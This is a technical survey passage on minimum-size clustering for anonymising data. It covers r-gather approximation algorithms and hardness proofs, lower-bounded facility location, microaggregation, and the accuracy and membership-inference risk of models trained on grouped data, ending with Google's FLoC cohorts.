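Feder and colleagues look for tight clusters, because a single cluster containing everybody would satisfy the minimum size but its centre would describe hardly anyone. The r-gather problem is to split the points into clusters of at least r and give each cluster a centre, so that the largest distance from any point to its centre is as small as possible.

The older k-center problem has the same objective but limits the number of clusters instead of their size. Its k is the number of clusters, not the k in k-anonymity. A k-center solution can isolate the people who most need to be grouped with others. With ages 20, 21, 24, 40, 41, 45, 46 and 90 and at most three clusters, the best solution puts the 90-year-old alone. An r-gather solution can have any number of clusters, but each must have at least r members. A data holder can also impose both limits. According to *Achieving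 anonymity via weak lower bound constraints for k-median and k-means* (2020), Feder and colleagues have an algorithm with an approximation ratio of 2 for both that version and r-gather.

### A solution within twice the optimum

The r-gather algorithm guesses the optimal radius, R, and tries to build clusters of radius 2R:

1. Check that every point has at least r − 1 others within 2R. If not, R is too small.
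2. Pick any uncovered point as a centre, and cover all points within 2R of it. Repeat until every point is covered.
3. Look for an assignment that gives each centre at least r points within 2R. If there is none, R is too small.
4. Attach each remaining point to any centre within 2R.

Step 3 is necessary because an earlier centre may have covered points that a later cluster needs to reach r members. For example, with ages 30, 31, 33, 34, 35 and 38, r = 3 and 2R = 4, the first centre, 30, covers everyone up to 34. The next centre, 35, then covers only itself and 38. Moving the 34-year-old to the second centre gives both clusters three members.

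For large datasets, the algorithm finds such moves by solving a network-flow problem. A source sends r units to each centre, a centre can pass one unit to each point within 2R, and each point can accept only one unit. If all the units reach points, every centre has r points of its own. Standard methods find the largest possible flow in polynomial time.

The procedure must succeed once R reaches the optimal radius. In an optimal clustering, every point is within R of its cluster's centre, so any two points in the same cluster are within 2R of each other. Every point therefore passes the check in step 1. The centres picked in step 2 are more than 2R apart, so they belong to different optimal clusters. Step 3 has a solution because each centre can be assigned its entire optimal cluster, which has at least r members, all within 2R. Step 4 never fails because step 2 covered every point.

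The result depends only on which points are within 2R of each other, so it is enough to try the distances between pairs of points as values of 2R. For 1,000 records, which form 499,500 pairs, a binary search over the sorted distances takes about 19 trials.

### A worked example

Take ages 20, 21, 24, 40, 41, 45 and 46, with r = 3, and let the algorithm pick centres in ascending order.

At 2R = 4, the first check fails because the 40-year-old has only one neighbour within four years. At 2R = 5, everyone has at least two neighbours. The algorithm picks 20 as a centre, which covers 21 and 24, and then 40, which covers 41 and 45. 46 is six years from 40, so it becomes a third centre. Three centres need nine points and there are only seven, so the attempt fails.

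The next distance between two of the ages is 6. At that distance, 40 also covers 46, and the algorithm stops with centres 20 and 40. The clusters have three and four members, and the radius is 6, the distance from 40 to 46.

The best radius is 5 if centres must be records, with 41 or 45 as the centre of the older group. If a centre can be any number, 43 reduces the radius to 3, so the algorithm's result is exactly twice this optimum. The result also depends on the order in which the algorithm picks records. At 2R = 5, starting the older group with 41 instead of 40 covers all four members and gives a radius of 5.

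A gap similar to the one between 5 and 3 appears in geographic data. *Disclosure risk in a geo-spatial setting* (2026) compares two ways to measure how large a circle must be to hide someone among k people. One centres the circle on the person, and the other lets the centre move. A circle centred on the person can become very large near the border of a populated area, because all the neighbours are on one side. Moving the centre further into the area usually shrinks the circle.

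For a single attribute such as age, an optimal clustering can be found exactly. *A Simple Algorithm for r-gatherings on the Line* (Nakano, 2019) shows that some optimal solution consists of groups of r to 2r − 1 consecutive points, and gives an algorithm that finds the best such groups in time proportional to r times the number of points. With r = 3, for example, seven sorted ages can be split only after the third or the fourth. If the first split has radius 3 and the second puts 20 and 40 at opposite ends of one group, giving it radius 10, the algorithm chooses the first.

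### Why no better ratio is possible

Like suppressing table cells, r-gather is NP-hard for general distances, and so is approximating it within any ratio below 2. One can prove this by turning a logic puzzle into distances. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and clauses such as "x is true or y is false", each with at most three alternatives, and the goal is to find values that satisfy every clause. It remains NP-hard when each variable occurs in at most three clauses.

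When r is at least 5, each variable x has two truth points, "x is true" and "x is false", and r − 2 helper points. The two truth points are at distance 1 from each other and from that variable's helpers. Each clause has a point at distance 1 from the truth points that would satisfy it. All other distances are 2.

Suppose a clustering has radius 1. A helper point has only two points at distance 1 and a clause point has at most three, which is too few for a cluster of five. All the centres are therefore truth points. The helpers of x must have one of x's two truth points as their centre. The two truth points cannot both be centres, because two clusters would require 2r points and at most r + 3 are close enough. The centres therefore give each variable one value, and each clause point is at distance 1 from a centre whose value satisfies the clause. Conversely, any solution of the puzzle gives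 a clustering of radius 1.

If the puzzle has no solution, the radius is at least 2. An algorithm with a ratio below 2 would have to find radius 1 whenever it is possible, which would solve the puzzle. Arkin, Gao and colleagues (2015) report in *The r-Gather Problem in Euclidean Space* that the original proof covered r above 6 and that Armon extended it in 2011 to every r above 2. Exact polynomial-time algorithms exist for r = 2, as they do for k = 2 in tables.

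This proof uses artificial distances, but the problem is not much easier for points in the plane. Arkin and colleagues show that when clusters are measured by their smallest enclosing circle, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than about 1.80 for r = 3 or 1.91 for larger r, unless P = NP.

The ratio of 2 does not depend on r, whereas the guarantees for k-anonymous tables get worse as k grows. One reason is that the cost of a cluster is itself a distance, while distances between pairs of rows do not determine how many stars a group needs. The objectives also differ, so the ratios are not directly comparable. A table's cost is the total loss over all cells, but r-gather counts only the worst radius. In the example with seven ages, a solution with radius 5 for the older group costs the same whether the younger group's centre is 21 or 24. (Costs that add up over all records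 need other algorithms.)

The radius also doesn't reflect the shape of a cluster, which matters for some uses. In an anonymous routing service, a user hides a start address by sending another address from the same cluster, then travels between the two without the service's help. van Dijk, Kißler and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diameter of r-Gather under Connectivity Constraints from Convex to Connected*, note that a cluster with a small radius can consist of disconnected pieces of the road network. They therefore require clusters to be connected and minimize the diameter, the largest distance between two members. Their algorithm for this version has an approximation ratio of 4.

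### Centres from a fixed list

Armon's 2011 paper also gives a different ratio, 3, for a related problem called r-gathering, in which centres must come from a given list and each centre used must serve at least r points. The standard example is assigning residents to emergency shelters. In a privacy setting, the list could contain round ages or district centres, which would keep real records from appearing as centres. If only multiples of ten are allowed as centres in the example with seven ages, the best radius is 6, with centres at 20 and 40.

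The restriction breaks one step of the earlier algorithm, because a picked record can no longer serve as a centre. The algorithm instead opens a permitted centre within R of that record, and at the optimal R there always is one. Picked records are more than 2R apart, so no permitted centre is within R of two of them, and the opened centres are all different. The other members of the record's optimal cluster are within 2R of the record, so they are within 3R of the opened centre. Ahmadian and Swamy (2016), in *Approximation Algorithms for Clustering Problems with Lower Bounds and Outliers*, use this method for a more general problem in which each centre has its own minimum size.

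The extra R is unavoidable in the worst case. This follows from the problem of dividing people into permitted teams of three, with each person in exactly one team. Each team becomes a permitted centre, at distance 1 from its members and 3 from everyone else, and r is set to 3. In a solution of radius 1, every open centre must serve exactly its own three members, so the open centres solve the team problem. If no such solution exists, someone must travel a distance of 3. An algorithm with a ratio below 3 could therefore solve the team problem.

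Some recent papers confuse the two results. *Massively Parallel and Dynamic Algorithms for Minimum Size Clustering* (2021) and *Geometric Hashing in MPC with Applications to Clustering and Stochastic Embeddings* (2026) both define r-gather without a list of centres but cite Armon's ratio of 3 as tight, although it applies to the version with a list. The best ratio is 2 when every user's location may be a centre, as Kumabe and Maehara explain in *r-Gather Clustering and r-Gathering on Spider* (2019). Van Dijk and colleagues also give 2 for r-gather and 3 for r-gathering.

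### Leaving out the outliers

A single unusual record can make a clustering much worse. If a 90-year-old joins the seven people in the example, the smallest possible radius with freely chosen centres rises from 3 to 22.5, because the 90-year-old has to share a cluster with somebody. Feder and colleagues therefore allow the holder to delete a fraction ε of the records and cluster the rest. Deleting the 90-year-old's record, one of the eight, brings the radius back to 3.

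The algorithm now also has to decide which records to delete, and its ratio rises to 4. Rösner and Schmidt reach the same ratio with a method that shows where the 4 comes from. They first ignore the minimum size and run an existing algorithm for k-center with outliers, which has a ratio of 2. For r-gather, the limit on the number of clusters can be n/r, since n records cannot form more clusters than that if each has at least r records. If the guessed radius is R, each remaining record is within 2R of its centre, but some clusters may be too small.

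The method fills undersized clusters by using network flow to move points from larger clusters or bring back deleted ones. A point may join a cluster only if it is within 2R of one of that cluster's original members. That member is within 2R of the centre, so the new point is within 4R of the centre. If the moves cannot fill every cluster, some part of the data has too many clusters, and the method clusters that part again with fewer. Rösner and Schmidt knew of no better ratio than 4 in 2018. The lower bound of 2 still applies, because deleting no points is a special case.

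Ahmadian and Swamy obtain a ratio of 5 when centres come from a fixed list. They say that deleting outliers lets analysts "focus on the data points of interest". Whether that is reasonable depends on the research question, because the deleted people are likely to be those far from everyone else on the chosen distance, such as the very old, people in remote places and people with rare combinations of attributes. Deletion protects them well, since the release contains neither their quasi-identifiers nor their diagnoses. But they would not be missing at random, and a study of frailty or rural health would lose some of the patients most relevant to it.

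A small ε does not prevent this. With 100,000 patients and ε = 1%, the holder may delete 1,000 people, which could include every patient from a small, isolated town, and the published radii would look better as a result. Readers who see only the clusters cannot tell who is missing, so the holder has to compare the deleted records with the rest before the release.

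## Minimum-size clustering with other cost measures and on very large data

The r-gather objective depends only on the largest cluster radius, so keeping the other clusters tight does not improve it. Take nine patients aged 20, 21, 22, 40, 41, 42, 60, 75 and 90, with r = 3. The 90-year-old's cluster must include at least two other patients, and the nearest are 75 and 60, so the largest radius is at least 15 however the holder groups the others. The six younger patients can share one cluster centred on 31, with radius 11, without changing the objective. The algorithm from the previous section merges them if it picks records in ascending order, because it first succeeds at 2R = 30, where its first centre, 20, covers everyone up to 42.

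### Costs that count every record

In cellular clustering, which Gagan Aggarwal, Feder and colleagues proposed alongside r-gather, each cluster costs its number of members times its radius, and the holder minimises the total. This suits a release of centres and radii, because readers know only that each member is somewhere within the radius. Two older measures use the actual distances. The k-median cost is the sum of all distances between records and their centres, and the k-means cost is the sum of their squares. (Here k is again the largest permitted number of clusters.) All three distinguish between the two ways of grouping the nine patients:

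| Clusters (ages) | Largest radius | Size × radius | Sum of distances | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–22, 40–42, 60–90 | 15 | 51 | 34 | 454 |
| 20–42, 60–90 | 15 | 111 | 90 | 1,054 |

These measures have the opposite weakness. In a file of 100,000 patients, a few people whose centre is 30 years from their true age add almost nothing to a sum of distances. Squaring the distances gives these errors more weight, but the errors of a large majority can still outweigh them. Ahmadian and Swamy study a compromise, the sum of the cluster radii, which gives a cluster of three the same weight as a cluster of 3,000. They reach an approximation ratio of 3.83 with minimum sizes, or 12.365 if the data holder may also delete outliers.

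### Facility location with a minimum demand

The algorithms for k-median with a minimum cluster size come from a logistics problem. A company chooses where to open depots, and pays a fee to open each one and a transport cost that depends on each customer's distance to a depot. In lower-bounded facility location, every open depot must also serve at least r customers.

Early algorithms met the minimum only in part. They removed it and instead added a surcharge to the cost of opening each depot. *On Facility Location with General Lower Bounds* (Li, 2018) uses a version in which the surcharge is four times the total distance from the depot to its r nearest customers. Suppose an open depot serves fewer than 2r/3 customers, and let a be the average distance to its r nearest. More than r/3 of those r customers use other depots, and at least one of them is within 3a. That customer's depot is at least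 as close to the customer as this one is, so another open depot is within 6a. Sending fewer than 2r/3 customers there adds less than 4ra to the transport cost. The surcharge is 4ra, so closing the depot saves money. Once no closure saves money, every depot serves at least 2r/3 customers, and the cost is at most six times the optimum. For r = 9, this permits clusters of six, which may be acceptable for a depot but violates a privacy rule that requires at least nine.

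Zoya Svitkina found the first algorithm with a constant ratio that meets the minimum in full. It moves all customers to the depots of such a partial solution, then decides which depots to close and where to send their customers. A depot that stays open with n customers needs r − n more, and one that closes can supply n. This makes the decision a known problem about suppliers with limited capacity, which has good algorithms, but the losses at each step multiply to a ratio of 448.

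In *Improved Approximation Guarantees for Lower-Bounded Facility Location*, Ahmadian and Swamy (2011) reduced the approximation ratio to 82.6. They removed the capacity limit from every supplier with a nonzero opening cost, which makes the second stage easier to approximate. They also chose a random value between 0.67 and 1 for the fraction of r that the first stage guarantees. Fixing that fraction at 0.75 gives a ratio of 92.84. Li then gave the first constant ratio, 4,000, for the case where each depot has its own minimum, although a single privacy threshold needs only the uniform version, where all depots share one minimum.

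Approximation ratios are far smaller without minimum cluster sizes. For facility location, the best known ratio was 1.488 for a long time. No polynomial-time algorithm can get below 1.463 under standard assumptions, and *Metric Facility Location at the Approximation Threshold* (2026) closes the gap between the two. For k-median, *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part II* (2026) is part of work that brings the ratio below 2.

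Trees are an exception. Kumabe and Maehara (2019), in *PTAS and Exact Algorithms for r-Gathering Problems on Tree*, solve lower-bounded facility location exactly when distances are measured along a tree, although minimising the largest distance on a tree is NP-hard. If two users cross the same link in opposite directions, they can swap facilities without raising the total cost or changing how many users each facility has. The algorithm therefore only needs to track how many users cross each link and in which direction.

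### From facility location to k-median

*Achieving anonymity via weak lower bound constraints for k-median and k-means*, by Anna Arutyunova and Melanie Schmidt, converts these results to k-median by combining two solutions: a facility location solution that meets the minimum cluster size but may have more than k clusters, and a solution with at most k clusters that is computed without the minimum. Merging whole clusters of the first solution reduces their number to k and keeps every cluster large enough.

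The cost stays bounded if each cluster of the first solution is assigned to the second solution's centre nearest its own. If a record is at distance a from its first centre and b from its second, then some centre of the second solution lies within a + b of the first centre, so the record ends up at most 2a + b from its new centre. The total cost is therefore at most twice the first solution's cost plus the second's. Each solution had one requirement fewer to meet than the final clustering, so its optimal cost is no higher. With approximation ratios of 82.6 for the first solution and 2 for the second, the final ratio is at most about 167.

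The conversion does not help with k-means, because squared distances violate the triangle inequality. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances of two steps of length 1 add up to only 2. The facility-location algorithms reroute records repeatedly, and with squared distances the error can grow each time. In 2021 Arutyunova and Schmidt knew of no polynomial-time algorithm with a constant ratio for k-means with strict minimum sizes.

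### Letting a record join two clusters

They therefore proposed weak lower bounds, under which a record may belong to several clusters and its distance to the centre is counted for each one. Suppose two towns 50 km apart have nine patients each, and r = 10. A strict clustering has to combine the towns, which gives a total distance of 9 × 50 = 450 km if the centre is in one of them. Under weak bounds, each town keeps its own cluster and adds one patient from the other, for a total of 100 km.

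The algorithm adds an estimate of the cost of filling each cluster to its opening cost, then solves the problem without minimum sizes. If a centre has too few records, the algorithm connects the nearest additional ones to it. Its approximation ratio for k-median is just over 6.5. Arutyunova and Schmidt can limit each record to two clusters, but with a larger constant. This also works for k-means.

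They consider the anonymity requirement met, since each cluster still contains r different people. That is reasonable when the holder publishes only centres and sizes, but lists of diagnoses can reveal a person's diagnosis. For example, an isolated patient's cluster might contain nine people borrowed from the nearest town, whose diagnoses also appear in the town's own list. If the tenth diagnosis does not, a reader who compares the two lists can tell that it belongs to the isolated patient. Strict clusters share no members, so this comparison would reveal nothing. Borrowed records also count twice in any total a researcher computes from the clusters, unless the holder corrects for them.

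### Microaggregation

Statistical offices developed their own form of minimum-size clustering, microaggregation, mainly for numerical data. They put similar records into small groups and replace each value with the group's mean. An early Eurostat paper, *Masking microdata using micro aggregation*, calls for groups of at least three in which no single observation dominates. The second condition matters for business data. If three firms have turnovers of 1, 2 and 300 million, their mean is 101 million, and anyone who knows that two of them are tiny can work out the third almost exactly.

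The usual aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances to the group means, as in k-means but with no limit on the number of groups. For a single column, *Faster optimal univariate microaggregation* (2024) finds the best grouping of sorted data in time proportional to the number of records. With several columns the problem is NP-hard, and most users rely on a heuristic called MDAV (maximum distance to average vector). *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* (2025) applies it to electricity data before training forecasting models. It works as follows:

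1. Compute the average of all records that have no group yet.
2. Find the record farthest from this average, and then the record farthest from that one.
3. Group each of the two with its r − 1 nearest neighbours among the remaining records.
4. Repeat while at least 3r records remain. If 2r or more are left after that, group the one farthest from their average with its r − 1 nearest neighbours. Whatever remains is the last group.
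5. Replace every value by its group's mean.

The nine patients' average age is 45.7. The 90-year-old is farthest from that average, and the 20-year-old is farthest from the 90-year-old. MDAV groups 60, 75 and 90, then 20, 21 and 22, and the last three patients form the third group. The published ages are 75, 21 and 41, each appearing three times. The overall average is still 45.7, and the published ages keep 91% of the original variance. The coarser grouping, with two clusters, would have kept 79%.

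*Hybrid Microaggregation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2018) points out that MDAV does less well when the natural groups are larger than r, because it puts exactly r records in nearly every group. For example, with r = 3 and ages 20, 21, 22, 23, 60, 61, 62 and 63, if MDAV starts from the youngest, it groups 20, 21 and 22 and leaves the 23-year-old with the four people in their sixties, so all five get a published age of 53.8. Two groups of four would have given means of 21.5 and 61.5. Later methods add a step that merges or splits groups to repair such cases. sdcMicro is a widely used disclosure-control package, and the *microaggregation* page of its documentation recommends a variant with more robust distances, or plain MDAV when speed matters.

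The result is k-anonymous with k = r only if the holder groups records on the whole quasi-identifier at once. Averaging age and income separately puts each person in one group for age and another for income, and the combination of the two means may be unique to that person.

### Data that are huge or keep changing

MDAV scans all remaining records for every pair of groups it forms. With a billion users and r = 1,000, that means about 500,000 scans of half a billion records on average. Large online services also gain and lose users constantly, and a single departure can greatly increase the best radius of a minimum-size clustering. Suppose two towns 100 km apart have exactly ten users each, all at the same address within each town, and r = 10. The best radius is zero. If one user leaves, the other nineteen must share a cluster, and the best radius rises to 50 km. In the k-center problem, which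 has no minimum size, deleting a point can never increase the best radius as long as centres can be anywhere, so fast methods for k-center do not carry over to minimum-size clustering.

*Massively Parallel and Dynamic Algorithms for Minimum Size Clustering*, by Alessandro Epasto and colleagues at Google, starts from a simpler algorithm than the one that uses network flow. For each point, the algorithm finds the smallest radius that contains r points, including the point itself, and R is the largest of these radii. It then repeatedly picks a point with no assigned points within R and forms a cluster from all the points within R of it, until no such point remains. Each of these clusters has at least r members. Every leftover point is within R of an assigned point and joins that point's cluster, so it is at most 2R from the centre. The optimal radius is at least R/2, because the point that determines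 R must share its cluster with another point at least R away. The approximation ratio is therefore 4, twice that of the flow algorithm, but each decision depends only on nearby points.

With ages 20, 21, 24, 40, 41, 45 and 46 and r = 3, R is 5. Starting from the youngest, the algorithm makes one cluster of 20, 21 and 24, centred on 20, and another of 40, 41 and 45, centred on 40. The 46-year-old is left over and joins the second cluster, at distance 6 from its centre.

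To run this on many machines, none of which can hold all the data, Epasto and colleagues treat it as a problem of choosing centres with no neighbours in common in a graph that links all points within R of each other. This graph can have far too many links to store, so they build a sparser near-neighbour graph, in which links may be somewhat longer than R and a point with r − 1 links needs no more. They find the links without comparing every pair by using random hash functions that tend to give nearby points the same value. The machines then choose centres by exploring only a small sample of each point's neighbourhood. They try values of R in parallel, each double the last, and keep the smallest that works.

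The efficiency of such a computation is measured mainly by the number of rounds in which machines exchange data. For n points with numerical coordinates, the number of rounds grows as (log n)^ε × log log n, where the user can choose any small positive ε. The approximation ratio is proportional to log(1/ε)/√γ, where γ determines how much memory the machines need in total, roughly n^γ times the size of the data. For a billion users, γ = 0.1 means about eight times the size of the data. The method also handles outliers and sums of distances, but for sums the ratio grows in proportion to r, so the guarantee is very weak when clusters must contain thousands of points.

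A second algorithm handles changing data by maintaining sets of well-separated representatives at many distance scales. It assigns up to r nearby points to each representative and keeps the rest in a pool. When a representative is removed, its points return to the pool and can be assigned to other representatives. To answer a query, the algorithm uses the smallest scale at which every representative has enough points. The approximation ratio is constant, and the update time is proportional to r and to a power of the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest distances. The update time also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the method suits map locations better than user profiles with hundreds of attributes.

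*Geometric Hashing in MPC with Applications to Clustering and Stochastic Embeddings* extends the parallel method from coordinates to more general distances, for data with low dimension in a suitable sense. With ε set to 1/log log n, the method needs on the order of (log log n)² rounds, and its ratio grows as log log log n. For a billion points, these expressions are about 24 and 2.3 (using base-2 logarithms), so the constants that multiply them, which the paper does not state, matter more than the growth rates.

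Van Dijk and colleagues show that, on networks such as roads, requiring clusters to be connected increases the smallest possible diameter by a factor of at most 3.5. Requiring each cluster to contain a shortest path between any two of its members can increase the smallest possible diameter without limit, even on planar networks. On trees, the two requirements are equivalent, and the best clustering takes polynomial time to find. Without either requirement, the problem is NP-hard on trees whose links have different lengths.

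### What a constant ratio is worth

A ratio of O(1) stays below some fixed number however large the data become, but that number could be 4 or 4,000. If the best clustering leaves patients 2 km from their centre on average, a ratio of 82.6 allows an average of 165 km, which might be no better than one cluster for a whole region. A large constant can reduce accuracy, but these algorithms still enforce the minimum size exactly, except in versions that allow clusters slightly smaller than r to gain speed or a better ratio. A data holder who uses those versions and has a strict threshold must raise r to compensate.

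Approximation ratios describe the worst case over all datasets, so a practitioner learns more by checking the result on the data at hand. This is easy for r-gather, since R/2 is a lower limit on the radius of any valid clustering. In the example with seven ages, R is 5, so no valid clustering can have a radius below 2.5. The algorithm's radius of 6 is therefore at most 2.4 times the optimum, well below the guaranteed factor of 4.

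## Minimum group sizes in model training and advertising cohorts

Neither a low approximation ratio nor a low information loss guarantees that a model trained on grouped data will predict well, so researchers have trained models on such data and measured their accuracy. Most use Adult, the US census extract on which Kenig and Tassa also tested their algorithm. The models use attributes such as education and marital status to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

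### Groups in the leaves of a decision tree

The simplest approach is to anonymise the training table, for instance with Mondrian, and train any model on the result. Friedman, Wolff and Schuster object in *Providing k-anonymity in data mining* (2007) that this can erase the columns the model needs most, so they apply the minimum group size to the model instead.

In their example, a mortgage company wants to publish a decision tree based on twelve past clients, so that applicants can check their chances. A decision tree sorts people by one question after another until they reach an endpoint, called a leaf. Outsiders may know each client's sex, age, marital status and whether they own a sports car, but not who was a bad risk. The tree has four leaves:

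| Leaf | Good risks | Bad risks |
|---|---|---|
| Young men | 3 | 0 |
| Old men | 1 | 2 |
| Married women | 0 | 3 |
| Unmarried women | 2 | 1 |

Each leaf holds three clients, so the tree reveals no more than a 3-anonymous table would, and it classifies ten of the twelve clients correctly. If the company could only delete whole columns, even 2-anonymity would require deleting either sex or everything else. A tree that uses only sex classifies eight clients correctly, while one that uses the other columns can do no better than random guessing.

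Friedman and colleagues measure privacy by the number of people an attacker cannot tell apart rather than by leaf size, because a tree may also use attributes that outsiders cannot see. In another example with six clients, John is the only married owner of a sports car and has a leaf to himself. If car ownership is public, the leaf reveals his loan record. If it is secret, an attacker cannot tell him apart from the other two married clients, who are in the leaf for people without sports cars, so the count is three. By the same reasoning, a cluster built partly on secret attributes can have a single member without identifying anyone.

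Their algorithm grows a decision tree in the usual way, by choosing the question that best separates the classes, but rejects any split that would leave fewer than k indistinguishable people in a group. They trained it on 30,162 records from the Adult dataset and tested it on 15,060. For k from 10 to 2,000, the error rate stayed between roughly 17% and 20%, compared with 24.5% for always predicting the lower income.

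This accuracy does not come with protection against attribute disclosure. A classifier works best when everyone in a leaf has the same class, like the married women in the mortgage tree, which is also when an attacker learns the most. When Friedman and colleagues required that no attacker could infer a person's income class with more than 85% confidence, their algorithm could not build a useful tree on the Adult dataset.

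### Groups fitted to an existing model

Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models*, choose groups that suit a model the data holder already has. Their method, developed at IBM, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the original data and record its prediction for each person.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions, with at least k records in every leaf.
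3. In each leaf, pick a typical record and copy its quasi-identifier values to all the others.
4. Retrain the original kind of model on the altered data.

People who get similar predictions from the model thus tend to share a group, even if they differ in ways that do not affect the prediction. The retrained model accepts ordinary records because its training data contain ordinary values instead of bands. On Adult and a consumer loan dataset, the method gave more accurate models than Mondrian and two other general-purpose algorithms, with k as high as 1,000. Fitting the tree to the true classes instead of the model's predictions worked about as well for simple models and slightly less well for neural networks.

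The privacy claim has two weak points. The typical record belongs to a real person, whose exact values remain in the training data many times. In the experiments, Goldsteen and colleagues fitted the tree to 40% of the records and anonymised a different 40%, so some groups could have had fewer than k members unless they checked the group sizes afterwards.

### Accuracy as k rises

*k-Anonymity in Practice* (Slijepčević, Henzl et al., 2021) compares four anonymisation algorithms on four datasets, using four kinds of classifier and values of k from 2 to 100. Its main measure of classifier performance is the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the classifier finds.

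On the Adult dataset, scores fell only slightly up to k = 100 with Mondrian and with two methods that group similar records directly. The fourth algorithm, which generalises whole columns, gave erratic results. At k = 85 it blanked out marital status, the attribute most strongly correlated with income, and one classifier then did no better than always guessing the most common class.

Mondrian can fail just as suddenly. On 20,640 California housing records, where the task was to predict closeness to the ocean, it worked well up to k = 78. At k = 79 it removed latitude from every group, and scores fell by up to 17%. On 830 mammography records, it produced only five groups at k = 58 and two at k = 72, which left the classifiers little to learn from. The highest workable k therefore depends on the number of records and on which columns the algorithm removes.

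Data preparation also affects accuracy. In early runs, Slijepčević and colleagues gave the classifiers age bands as text labels, and accuracy rose with k because there were fewer distinct labels to handle. Replacing each band with its average value removed this effect. Their results for microaggregation are harder to explain. With a variant of MDAV on Adult, accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the same class once groups had about 20 members, whereas an earlier study by Rodríguez-Hoyos and colleagues had found little loss. The earlier study did not give enough detail for Slijepčević and colleagues to repeat it.

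They also anonymised each dataset before splitting it into training and test records, so their classifiers were trained and tested only on anonymised records. Friedman's and Goldsteen's teams tested on unaltered data, which is closer to how a company would use a model.

*Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* (2025) proposes a method that seeks a better balance between accuracy and several privacy risks. The method exposed fewer people to linking attacks than a k-anonymity algorithm did in most comparisons on two datasets. But for k = 10, 15 and 20, it left more people in groups whose members all had the same sensitive value.

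### Are the quasi-identifiers worth releasing?

A model trained on a k-anonymous table may get its accuracy from columns outside the quasi-identifier, which k-anonymity does not require the data holder to alter. Brickell and Shmatikov (2008), in *The Cost of Privacy*, tested this by deleting the quasi-identifier. On the Adult dataset, a decision tree predicted income correctly for 82.8% of people with their exact age, sex and race, and for 82.4% without them. Grouping these attributes instead of deleting them could therefore improve accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Of the six attributes they tried to predict, only marital status became much harder to predict without age, sex and race, with accuracy falling from 69.4% to 58.6%.

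Brickell and Shmatikov then measured how much an attacker gains when the data holder releases age, sex and race. Without these attributes, the attacker's best guess at a person's occupation is right 13.3% of the time. With their exact values the figure is 23.7%, and in a 1,000-anonymous table it is still 22.2%. Groups of at least 1,000 people therefore removed only about a seventh of the attacker's advantage, because people of the same age, sex and race tend to have similar jobs. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that deleting either the quasi-identifier or the sensitive attribute usually gives the same accuracy as k-anonymizing the table, with better privacy.

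Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, reply that the comparison is biased towards this conclusion. Brickell and Shmatikov's researcher can use columns that the attacker does not know, so the researcher already predicts well without the quasi-identifier and gains less from it. Li and Li also deny that a gain in knowledge has the same value for both. A release showing that half the people near a small town have cancer may harm residents who want insurance, but it can also lead to the discovery of a polluted site. A release showing that one of two people in a group has cancer harms them without helping research. Li and Li would therefore measure privacy by the worst-off individual and usefulness by how accurately the release describes large populations.

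These are good reasons not to subtract one gain from the other. But Li and Li accept that data that prevent attribute disclosure cannot improve classifiers much, and they leave classification out of their own measure of usefulness. A data holder who wants to train a classifier should still train a second one without the quasi-identifier. If the two are equally accurate, there is no reason to include the quasi-identifier.

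### Membership inference

A company may keep its training table secret and release only the model, but the model can still reveal who was in the data. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that the record was in the training set reveals the person's diagnosis. The attack in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on. The attacker trains imitations of the target model on known data, then trains a classifier to recognise this difference.

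Goldsteen and colleagues also gave their attacker knowledge of part of the training data. Half the records they tested came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They compared their method with differentially private training, which adds noise during training to limit each person's influence on the model. Lower values of its parameter ε give stricter protection. The random forests in the table combine the predictions of many decision trees.

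| Data and model | Protection | Accuracy on new records | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | none | 83% | 58% |
| Adult, random forest | k = 50 | 83% | 51% |
| Adult, random forest | ε = 1 | 79% | 50% |
| Adult, neural network | none | 89% | 53% |
| Adult, neural network | k = 25 | 82% | 50% |
| Adult, neural network | ε = 2.11 | 83% | 50% |
| Loans, random forest | none | 92% | 67% |
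| Loans, random forest | k = 100 | 92% | 51% |
| Loans, random forest | ε = 10 | 81% | 50% |
| Loans, neural network | none | 95% | 54% |
| Loans, neural network | k = 200 | 92% | 50% |
| Loans, neural network | ε = 3.1 | 87% | 50% |

Grouping looks best on the loan data, where it almost entirely stopped a fairly successful attack without reducing the forest's accuracy. For the neural network trained on the Adult data, grouping lowered accuracy by seven points while stopping an attack that was barely better than guessing.

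Average attack accuracy can also hide risks to a few people. Against the differentially private loan forest, the attack found fewer than 1% of the members, but 66% of the records it picked out were members. The k-anonymous loan forest still classified all its training records correctly but only 92% of new ones. Membership attacks exploit this kind of difference, so a different attack might succeed. No theorem about k-anonymity rules this out. Differential privacy does limit the success of every possible attack, although the limit is weak when ε is as high as 10.

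The method also fails on data with many attributes per person. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping histories, accuracy fell from 66% to at most 24% even with k = 2. Differentially private training reached 42%.

### Google's advertising cohorts

The largest trial of minimum-size clustering involved web browsers. Advertising companies follow people across websites with third-party cookies, identifiers that a company stores in a browser and reads back on every site that carries its content. In 2020 Google announced it would remove these cookies from Chrome and proposed Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) as a replacement. Advertisers would see only the ID number of a browser's cohort, a group of thousands of browsers with similar browsing histories.

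*Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) describes how Google formed its advertising cohorts. Each browser listed the domains it had visited in the past seven days and reduced the list to a string of bits with a method called SimHash. SimHash gives every domain a fixed random number for each bit, and sets the bit to 1 if the visited domains' numbers add up to more than zero. Browsers with similar histories therefore tend to have similar strings.

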